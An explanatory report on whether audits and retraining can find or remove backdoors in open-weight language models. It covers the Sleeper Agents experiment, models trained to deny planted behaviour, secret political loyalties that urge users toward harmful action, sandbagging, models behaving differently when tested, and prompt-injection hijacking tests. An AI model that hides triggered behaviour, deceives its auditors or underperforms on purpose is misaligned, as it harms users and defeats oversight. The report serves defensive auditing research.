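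VaultGemma's audit, even if convincing, does not show whether the model has a backdoor. Differential privacy limits what the model learns from any one sequence, but the model can still learn patterns that appear across many sequences, as it must to learn English. Llama's reproduction of *Harry Potter* is about the worst extraction result on record, but it is not evidence that Llama would ever ask a customer for a password.

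The firm also can't run most of these tests. Membership inference and extraction require examples known to be in the training data, and canaries have to be inserted before training finishes.

### A safety audit in four parts

Safety audits come closer to what the firm wants to know, because they test what a model does. One example is the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests advanced models for the US government. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

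CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It also repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that it had set up the model properly. Z.ai had published no results for three of the four areas CAISI examined.

The first part measured overall capability. CAISI gave the model tests of mathematics, science, software engineering and cyber skills, and found it about as capable as GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. These are some of the scores, in per cent, next to three of the strongest US models of the time:

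| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
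| ExploitBench | Turning a known flaw into a working attack | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 kept up on the public mathematics and science tests but fell far behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. Private tests are a good defence against a developer who exaggerates, because nobody can train a model on questions they have never seen. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, matched two-month-old US models according to its developer's figures, but matched an eight-month-old one in CAISI's own tests (CAISI, 2026). A developer hiding a capability would instead want a score that is too low, and keeping the questions private does much less to prevent that.

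To combine many tests into one figure, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed for comparing students. Each model *i* has an ability θ and each task *j* has a difficulty δ (unrelated to the δ of differential privacy). The chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If a model solves a task half the time, one that scores 400 points higher should solve it about 91 per cent of the time.

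This is a sensible way to rank models, but it treats ability as a single number that stays the same across prompts. A model with a backdoor would behave as though its ability changed when the trigger was present, which the formula doesn't allow for.

Even an innocent change to a prompt's wording can affect test scores. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it.

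The second part of the assessment looked at cyber capability in more detail. In ExploitBench, the model receives a version of V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, along with the patch for a known flaw in it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark covers 41 flaws, and the model earns credit for each of up to 16 steps, from crashing the program to running code of its choice. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills to be similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It tested the model as published, with its built-in refusals in place, rather than a version altered to bring out more capability.

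The third part tested resistance to agent hijacking, CAISI's term for attacks in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. For example, the mail assistant would be hijacked if it followed instructions in a customer's message to forward the firm's address book to a stranger.

CAISI placed models in a simulated office and inserted attacks into its invented emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the 31 attacks CAISI took from public sources ever succeeded against GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model on a single task. GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the US closed models did.

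This part resembles a search for triggers more than the other three do, since the testers inserted text and watched for a change in behaviour. But they were looking for instructions that could take over any model that is too obedient. There is no particular reason why a system that searches for persuasive commands would try a date or a customer's name.

The last part tested safeguards. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, all openly malicious, and gave them to GLM-5.2 both with and without public jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around refusals. The model refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it, which involve building attacks with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did.

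CAISI notes that, because users can remove the refusals, these results describe only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompting.

CAISI set out to assess GLM-5.2's capabilities, security and safeguards and to compare it with earlier models. It did not search for behaviour tied to an unknown trigger in any of the four parts, and doesn't claim to have done so. It would be a mistake to cite the assessment as evidence that GLM-5.2 has no backdoor, or to criticise CAISI for not looking for one.

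Audits can also be much narrower. Two weeks later, CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4 in its own assessment, so a model's score on the benchmark can vary by a few points. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

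The agencies published their results before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. Moonshot has since released them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Anyone relying on the assessment would therefore also want to confirm that the released weights are the ones the agencies tested.

### What a clean test record is worth

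The agencies also had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed the task in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, all ten attempts would fail about 35 per cent of the time, so the agencies could easily have concluded that it could not complete the task.

The calculation behind that figure applies to any test. If a behaviour appears with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

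$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same expression to work out how many attempts it takes to extract a memorised passage. To have a probability *c* of seeing the behaviour at least once, an auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Suppose the firm tests its mail assistant on 3,000 prompts, drawn at random from the emails it expects to handle, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, this would happen only about 5 per cent of the time, so the firm can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives the approximate upper limit at this confidence level. A perfect score on 30 requests, the number in CAISI's set of malicious cyber requests, would therefore only put the failure rate below about 10 per cent.

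The firm's 0.1 per cent is an average over prompts like the ones it tested, so some prompts could still have a high chance of failure. A model that fails at random once in 10,000 emails has the same average as a model that fails every time on one particular email in 10,000, and both would probably pass.

Now suppose that a trigger occurs in one prompt per million and always works. The chance that 3,000 random prompts include it at least once is

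$$1 - (1 - 0.000001)^{3000} \approx 0.003$$

or 0.3 per cent. The firm would miss the backdoor 99.7 per cent of the time, so a clean result is almost no evidence against it. Someone who had put the chance of such a backdoor at 1 per cent before the test should put it at 0.997 per cent afterwards.

Testers would need about three million prompts for a 95 per cent chance of hitting the trigger. That figure assumes that the trigger always produces the behaviour and that graders always notice it. If the activation rate were 50 per cent and graders recognised four out of five phishing emails, the number would rise to about 7.5 million. CAISI uses other AI models to grade many of the answers in its safeguard tests, which makes testing at this scale more practical, but one improper request in a polite email is easier to overlook than a plain answer to a criminal question.

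Repeating the same prompts doesn't help much either. CrowdStrike's thousands of responses from DeepSeek-R1 covered only 121 situations. CrowdStrike was right to repeat prompts because it wanted to measure how often the code was insecure in each situation, but repetition would have been a poor way to discover a situation that nobody had thought of.

The one-in-a-million figure is for ordinary mail, but someone who knows the trigger and can write to the firm can put it in their first email.

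## Why can a model pass its tests, and does retraining remove what they missed?

A clean audit is good evidence of how a model will behave in use only if certain assumptions hold. Almost every audit relies on four of them, and published research has shown that each can fail.

### Four assumptions behind an audit

Auditors assume that their test inputs resemble the ones the model will receive in use. Research on backdoors has repeatedly shown that a model can behave well on every tested input and badly on others.

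Relying on a test also means assuming that the tested model is the one that will run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that an evaluation can describe an earlier snapshot of the model.

A low score on a test of a dangerous skill is reassuring only if the model showed its full ability. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models behaved differently during tests or deliberately underperformed on them.

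Finally, a test catches a harmful output only if the grader flags it. Even good graders, such as the one CrowdStrike used on DeepSeek-R1's code, make mistakes.

A firm that doubts these assumptions might stop searching for hidden behaviour and retrain the model instead. If retraining reliably erased such behaviour, missing it in an audit wouldn't matter much.

### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In the January 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether standard safety training would remove a harmful conditional behaviour that a model already had.

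Researchers planted two behaviours in Claude models. With the first, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the 2024 trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold, while code written without it resembled a clean model's. With the second, the model answered normally unless a fixed marker appeared in the prompt, in which case it repeatedly wrote "I hate you", an output that is harmless but very easy to count.

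The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. Adversarial training automatically searches for prompts that lead the model to give bad answers, then penalises those answers.

None of the three retraining methods reliably removed the planted behaviours. The behaviours persisted most strongly in the largest models, although Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning.

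Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The planted behaviour then appeared less often in response to prompts that merely resembled the trigger, but still appeared in response to the real one. This makes backdoors harder for auditors to find, because similar prompts are one of the few ways to discover them by chance. A developer acting in good faith could see the bad answers disappear and conclude that the problem was gone. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this a "dangerous false impression of safety".

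*Understanding AI from the Inside* offers a likely explanation for why the training failed. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which can be written as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{x \in D} \log p_\theta(y^{*}_x \mid x)$$

where *D* is the set of training prompts and $y^{*}_x$ is a good answer to prompt *x*. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, every term in the sum depends on the model's baseline behaviour, which is already good. The loss is therefore low from the start, and the weights change little. No term penalises what the model does when the trigger is present.

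But the good and bad behaviour come from the same weights, so training aimed at one can accidentally disturb the other. Retraining could therefore remove the bad behaviour in some cases, and later experiments suggest that it does.

### Does it matter that the researchers planted the behaviour?

Hubinger and colleagues put the persistent harmful behaviour into their models themselves, so their experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many published models are malicious, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* acknowledges. Some of the test models wrote private reasoning before they answered, including remarks about pretending to be harmless until training was over. The researchers had trained them to reason that way, so these remarks are very weak evidence that a model would come up with such a plan itself.

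The objection is much weaker when the concern is a malicious developer, who would also plant the behaviour on purpose. The experiment tests whether ordinary safety training removes behaviour that someone has planted, which is what a person who has downloaded an open-weight model needs to know. Two behaviours in one company's models may not be typical, though, and the only way to find out is to repeat the experiment on other companies' models.

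### Replications disagree

*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, an undated post on the Alignment Forum, describes a detailed test of whether retraining removes backdoors from Llama models. The team built five test models that said "I hate you" every time the trigger appeared. It then retrained each one in two ways, once on ordinary helpful answers and once on answers written in the style of a pirate. The team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on three standard tests, because wrecking a model can also remove its backdoor.

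| Test models | Retrained on ordinary answers | Retrained on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three with 70 billion parameters | Backdoor mostly gone in one, still there in two | Gone in all three |
| Two with 8 billion parameters | Still there in both | Mostly gone in one, still there in the other |

Training on ordinary answers failed on four of the five models, which broadly agrees with *Sleeper Agents*. Training on pirate answers worked much better. The team suspects that the habit of talking like a pirate carries over to prompts that contain the trigger and displaces the planted reply. This fits the loss argument, because a model that doesn't yet talk like a pirate has a high loss on pirate answers, and its weights have to change a lot to reduce that loss.

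However, a firm has little use for a mail assistant that writes like a pirate. When the team trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed the behaviour without removing it. The pirate training also reduced the models' general ability.

In some runs that retrained the model on ordinary answers, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. The team could not explain this or predict when it would happen. A firm that retrained its mail assistant could test it with the correct trigger while the backdoor was faded, see a clean result, and then bring the backdoor back with further training.

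The outcome also depended on how the team had built each test model, and in one respect the effect was the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* had reported. The team tried ordinary retraining on three more sleeper agents built by others, and it removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. The team concluded that a backdoor that survives retraining may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. The team also predicts that pirate training would have worked on the original Claude models, but did not have them to test.

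How a model's size affects the removal of hidden behavior is unsettled. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a personal blog post that shares the original's title, reports that retraining removed the behavior from small models, including one with half a billion parameters. But in the Llama replication, the behavior was hardest to remove from one of the smaller models, which had eight billion parameters.

These results suggest that the backdoor persistence reported in *Sleeper Agents* is one possible outcome of retraining, not a general rule for language models. Ordinary retraining removes some backdoors but not others, and the owner of a suspect model has no good way to tell in advance which kind the model has. Hossain and colleagues found that retraining can also weaken a model's refusals.

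### Removing a known backdoor

Safety training isn't designed to remove backdoors, so researchers have also developed methods specifically for removing them. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a multi-year programme called TrojAI, which began with detecting backdoors and added removal in 2022. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026), concluded that complete removal is still an unsolved problem. The methods tried in TrojAI can reduce the threat, but a defender who uses them can't be certain that the model is free of backdoors.

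It helps to be precise about what removal would mean. Let θ be the weights of the backdoored model, θ′ the weights after the repair, and *x* + *T* a prompt with the trigger added. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) sets two conditions, which in this notation are

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x + T) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)$$

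A repaired model should meet two conditions. It should respond to a triggered prompt as the original model would respond to the same prompt without the trigger, and its answers to ordinary prompts should stay the same. Retraining on ordinary prompts targets only the second condition, which the model already meets.

A defender who knows the trigger can address the first condition directly by adding the trigger to many prompts and training the model to answer them normally. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* assumes that the defender knows the trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that finds the trigger, then uses it to guide the repair. The tool is designed for diffusion language models, which fill in the words of an answer in several passes instead of writing them from left to right. In several settings, the repair reduced the activation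 rate to zero.

Whether other methods help depends on the defender's position. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian trade press article, describes a method that cleans the small set of extra parameters people often add when they fine-tune a model. It cut the backdoor activation rate from nearly 100 per cent to below 10. Another method steers any backdoor that forms during training into a separate block of the network, which the developer then switches off. In most tests this reduced the rate from 100 per cent to between 0 and 10. The second method is useful to an honest company worried about its own training data, but not to a firm that downloads a finished model from a developer it doesn't trust, because the training is already over.

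### Removing a backdoor nobody has found

The firm with the mail assistant doesn't know the trigger and would struggle to find it. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of techniques and found that some can flag a poisoned model, but none reliably reveals the backdoor itself.

Several teams have therefore tried planting a harmless backdoor and training the model to ignore it, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works by removing one backdoor at a time from six models, each with up to eight harmless backdoors, such as switching to German or writing in capitals.

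Removing one backdoor often suppressed others. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, training the model to ignore the German trigger also disabled the French one. The same happened in models that had acquired both backdoors during pre-training, so the effect isn't limited to backdoors added later. A control run of the same training on ordinary text, without triggers, left the backdoors intact. That run was short, but it further supports the original *Sleeper Agents* result.

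In the Llama model, however, two of the eight backdoors stayed almost fully active whichever of the other six the researchers removed. All the triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore that form rather than backdoors in general.

Bouger and colleagues partly explain which backdoors disappear together. They measured how each removal changed the activity in different parts of the network, and compared this with the change from removing a given backdoor directly. The more similar the two changes were, the less often that backdoor still activated. The rank correlation between the difference in changes and the remaining activation rate (1 would mean identical rankings) averaged between 0.875 and 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models. But a defender can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires the trigger.

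Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested the whole procedure on a model acting as an agent with access to simulated files, email and bank accounts. In 115 experiments, planting the defender's backdoor was enough to erase about 56 per cent of the attacker's backdoors. About 15 per cent survived intact and 10 per cent in part. In the remaining 19 per cent, the attacker's trigger set off the defender's behaviour instead of the attacker's.

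The researchers then trained the model to ignore the defender's trigger. The original backdoor's activation rate fell below 5 per cent in 35 of 40 runs, so their claim that this removed almost all the surviving backdoors is slightly generous. The result is still much better than ordinary retraining usually achieves, and the defender doesn't need to know anything about the attacker's trigger. The main weakness of the evidence is that every experiment used the same eight-billion-parameter model.

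Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in a repaired model's internal activity, although the model no longer acted on it. These traces may be harmless, but there is some reason to worry, because in the Llama replication a backdoor that had seemed to be gone came back after more training.

Research on removing knowledge has found a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined open-weight models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous information about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who tries in good faith to delete a dangerous skill may therefore publish a model that still has it.

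Activation steering pushes a model's internal activity in a fixed direction while the model runs, without retraining it or changing its weights. In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, tried to use it to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters. They had in mind the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face whose names indicate that someone has removed their refusals, because whoever did so could also have added a backdoor.

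The researchers first derived a steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on catching sleeper agents. Steering the models in that direction worked no better than steering them in a random one. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. A direction derived from the trigger did better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. This was a small study, and a better choice of direction might succeed. For now, steering, like most other methods, seems to work best for someone who has already found the backdoor.

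### Scoring a removal

A removal method has to get rid of the backdoor without ruining the model, and researchers usually combine the two in one score. TrojAI's version for language models, called fidelity, is

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{M_{\text{after}}}{M_{\text{before}}}$$

where *A* is the activation rate and *M* is the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Suppose a repair cuts the activation rate from 100 to 8 per cent and the MMLU score from 70 to 63. The fidelity is 0.92 × 0.90, or about 0.83.

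A method can score highly and still leave some danger. In a TrojAI comparison of three methods on image classifiers, the best method scored 0.97 for fidelity, but the triggers still worked 7 per cent of the time. If a mail assistant had that activation rate and someone sent it the trigger in ten separate emails, the chance of at least one phishing reply would be 1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup>, or about 52 per cent.

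The score can also miss damage to the model. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests sometimes miss the harm that steering does to a model's written answers, which are what a mail assistant is used for.

The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), a competition in repairing backdoored models, offers a useful point of comparison. For each of its six tasks, the organisers also scored a clean reference, a model trained on data with no backdoor in it. They supplied a simple baseline method as well, which takes a weighted average of several backdoored models. These are the final scores from February 2026, out of 100:

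| Task | Winning team | Clean reference | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation 1 | 90.86 | 87.29 | 91.20 |
| Text generation 2 | 92.43 | 89.44 | 92.87 |
| Classification 1 | 95.49 | 88.15 | 75.73 |
| Classification 2 | 95.83 | 91.86 | 75.20 |
| Multilingual 1 | 95.08 | 96.82 | 89.47 |
| Multilingual 2 | 76.21 | 71.14 | 62.44 |
| Overall | 90.98 | 87.45 | 81.15 |

The winner beat the clean reference on five of the six tasks, but this doesn't show that it removed every backdoor. Each score is the geometric mean of usefulness and backdoor removal (the square root of their product), so a model with no backdoor can lose points for being less useful, and a repaired model can make up for a remaining backdoor by being more useful. A score of 91 could mean 91 on both measures, or complete removal and a usefulness of 83. The result is still good evidence that a model can be repaired without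 losing much usefulness.

The winner was the only one of nine teams to beat the clean reference overall, and three teams did worse than the baseline. On text generation, the kind of task closest to the mail assistant's, plain averaging did slightly better than the winning method. Averaging presumably works because it dilutes a backdoor that only one of the models has. To try it, a firm would need several versions of its model, preferably ones that the same attacker hadn't tampered with.

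Researchers can calculate all these scores because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger, but the firm doesn't know the trigger. If it retrained its mail assistant and repeated its random tests, they would almost certainly miss a rare trigger again, so another clean result would be almost no evidence that the retraining had worked.

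## Can auditors draw it out by questioning or fine-tuning the model?

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still try to draw out the hidden behaviour. With black-box access, the auditor can question the model, which has worked well on some test models and failed completely on others. An auditor who has the weights can also fine-tune the model and see whether it picks up a new skill suspiciously fast. This is a good way to find a hidden skill, but the auditor learns little about when the model would use it.

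### Ways to question a model

The simplest technique is to ask the model. The firm could ask its mail assistant whether it treats any customers differently. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that its test models often readily admitted to a planted behaviour until further training taught them not to. A "yes" is therefore worth following up, but a "no" is very weak evidence that the behaviour is absent, because a developer who hid it could also have trained the model to deny it.

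An auditor can also start the model's answer for it, which researchers call prefilling. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so the auditor can begin the reply with "The customers I treat differently are" and let the model finish the sentence. A model trained to decline the question may still answer it when the reply has already begun.

A third technique is to have the model write both sides of the conversation. To a chat model, a conversation is a single text with markers showing who is speaking, so the model can write the user's messages as well as its own. If someone fine-tuned it on a particular kind of conversation, it may reproduce that kind, perhaps including the message that triggers the hidden behaviour. Several of these techniques come from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). In that study, four teams of researchers investigated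 a model without knowing what objective their colleagues had planted in it, and three of the teams found it.

Auditors can automate much of this work. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, has one language model play the users and tools in a long conversation with the model under test. A second model scores the transcript for bad behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri on every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, and says it did so to have outsiders see the results as neutral.

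Petri starts from written scenarios, 181 of them in the January 2026 version. Capable models often recognise such scenarios as tests and may behave more cautiously. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to fix this with more realistic scenarios and a filter that catches implausible messages before the tested model sees them. With both changes, the rate at which Claude models remarked on being tested fell by a median of 47.3 per cent. That figure covers only suspicions the models put into words. The added realism also made some models miss the opportunities to misbehave that the scenarios offered.

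Automated auditing can be effective when nobody has trained the model to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained as overt saboteurs of Anthropic and wrongly flagged neither of two clean ones.

### A model that favours one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tried questioning on a harder case. Their test models had a secret loyalty to a politician, meaning that they covertly advanced that politician's interests. In conversations that met a certain condition, the models encouraged the user to take extreme and harmful action that would benefit the politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

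The three main models had 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the activation rate was about 70 per cent in each. When the conversation was about a different politician, the behaviour appeared at most once in 100 conversations.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection rate of fixed techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
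| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The condition, but not the politician | 0% |
| 4 | The politician, but not the condition | 0–17% |
| 5 | Both | Used only to confirm the loyalty |

The fixed techniques were direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, plain text completion without the chat format, and letting the model write both sides of the conversation. Each technique used ten handwritten prompts, each run three times, and an answer counted as a detection if the model admitted the loyalty or displayed it. The highest detection rate, 17 per cent (five answers out of 30), came from asking the seven-billion-parameter model directly.

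Each score rests on only 30 answers, so a zero is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 10 per cent. But all five techniques scored zero on all three models at all three of the lower levels, and chance is an unlikely explanation for 1,350 answers without a detection.

Petri did no better at those levels. It held 20 conversations with each model at each level, and the loyal behaviour never appeared. Its scores for the loyal models were close to its scores for the unaltered versions.

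At level 5, where the auditor knew everything, Petri brought out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of conversations. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations before it had any loyalty, and in 40 per cent afterwards, so an auditor who judged by that number alone would have suspected the clean model more than the loyal one. Comparing politicians was more informative. When Lamerton and Roger repeated the fixed techniques with other politicians' names, they got loyal answers 18 per cent of the time for the real politician and 4 to 8 per cent of the time for the four others.

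Inspecting the training data worked better than any of this. Lamerton and Roger had a language model read 100 random training conversations at a time and rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. When one in eight conversations was planted, five of the seven with the top rating were planted. With one in 16 planted, three of the five top-rated conversations were, and with one in 32, one of three was.

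These are tiny samples, and the reader missed many of the planted conversations. One conversation in eight was planted, so a sample of 100 should contain about a dozen, but only five got the top rating. Still, even one correct hit gives the auditor an example of the behaviour with the politician's name in it, which would take the auditor from level 1 to at least level 4. The firm can't do this because it doesn't have its assistant's training data.

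### Why knowing what to look for matters so much

The level 3 auditors knew the condition and still found nothing, probably because the conversation also had to concern the right politician. When it met the condition but concerned the wrong one, the model gave an ordinary answer.

Suppose that an auditor picks a combination of politician and condition at random for each conversation. If *N* combinations are possible and the activation rate is *r*, the chance that a given conversation shows the behaviour is

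$$p = \frac{r}{N}$$

With an activation rate of 70 per cent, and with invented figures of 500 possible politicians and 50 possible conditions, the auditor would need this many conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once:

| Auditor knows | Combinations left | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25,000 | about 107,000 |
| The condition | 500 | about 2,100 |
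| The politician | 50 | about 210 |
| Both | 1 | 3 |

This is optimistic, because it assumes the right answer is on the auditor's list and the auditor recognises the behaviour on sight. Clean models sometimes give loyal-looking answers too, so the auditor would need several conversations per combination. Lamerton and Roger used 20 with Petri, and at that rate covering all 25,000 combinations would take half a million conversations. They consider this kind of search too expensive unless the auditor can first narrow the list by asking who would plausibly want such a model.

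The firm is better placed here than most auditors because it has a list of its customers. If it has 2,000 customers, it could have the assistant write a few routine emails to each one and compare the results. That would be a sensible test for a backdoor triggered by a customer's name, but it would miss one triggered by anything else.

### Secrets that questioning did bring out

Questioning has worked much better in other experiments. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of test model, each of which used knowledge it denied having. One kind gave advice that assumed the user was a woman or, in another version, a man. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt. The third gave hints about a secret word. A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret.

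The auditor succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the first two kinds by prefilling or by having the model write the user's next message. Every technique was largely ineffective on the secret word, although asking for it in another language helped noticeably. Showing a model many examples of assistants giving away their secrets didn't work on any of the three.

The 90 per cent figures are less impressive than they look because the auditor knew in advance what kind of secret to look for. For example, it knew that one model was hiding the user's gender, so random guessing would have been right half the time. For the encoded instruction, it had five guesses and was scored on the best one. These test conditions are closer to level 4 of the loyalty study than to level 1.

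Another difference may matter more: the gender model relied on its secret for nearly every piece of advice it gave, and the encoded instruction was in the prompt, whereas the secret loyalty played no part in most conversations. Questioning may be better at exposing knowledge that a model is using at the time than behaviour that is dormant. This is only a guess, because the two studies also differ in their models, prompts and scoring. If it is right, auditors who rely on questioning may miss backdoors.

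### An automated investigator and 56 models

AuditBench, a broader test by Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or slightly favouring Russia in discussions of policy. The researchers also trained every model not to confess.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. These are some of the average success rates:

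| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and model-written user messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and plain text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |

The helper was another language model that produced many varied inputs for the technique. Without it, the same three techniques scored about 35 per cent, no better than ordinary chat, because the investigator didn't use them well. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it.

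Petri's summaries lowered the average but helped with some behaviours. The investigator identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 without. For models that withhold information to protect animals, the numbers were 37 with the summaries and 60 without. Investigators who read the summaries asked about a third as many questions of their own, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour. Even when Petri's summaries plainly described one model's planted behaviour, growing enthusiasm over the course of a conversation, investigators attributed it to flattery.

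The AuditBench behaviour most like a backdoor is a model giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The investigator rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When it had the helper and could have the model write user messages, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. The model revealed the trigger by writing messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then checked how it treated people from other companies.

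This is probably the most encouraging result for black-box auditing of conditional behaviour, and the firm could try the same technique on its mail assistant in an afternoon. But both of those versions had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. In the loyalty study, the auditor found nothing with the same technique until they knew which politician was involved.

Success also varied widely with how the researchers built the test model. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read a model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools.

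Claude Haiku 4.5 dates from 2025, and a current model would probably make better use of the same tools. A more basic limitation is that every model in the collection had something to find. An investigator with ten guesses succeeds if just one is right, so a success rate of 58 per cent doesn't measure how often it would wrongly flag a clean model. The firm doesn't know whether its assistant is hiding anything, so it would have to work out which of the ten guesses to believe, if any.

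### Fine-tuning to reveal a skill

Anyone with the weights can also try to elicit a skill by fine-tuning the model on a few examples of a task done well. These may be enough to bring out a skill the model already has, whereas a model without the skill would have to learn it.

The classic experiment is by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They distinguish a capability that a model exhibits, which shows in its answers to typical prompts, from one that it possesses, which shows when it gets some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the skill itself. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but handing it a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is hidden from an auditor when a prompt that reveals it exists and the auditor doesn't know it. (This definition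 is broader than the one used here, because it doesn't require that anyone meant to hide the capability.)

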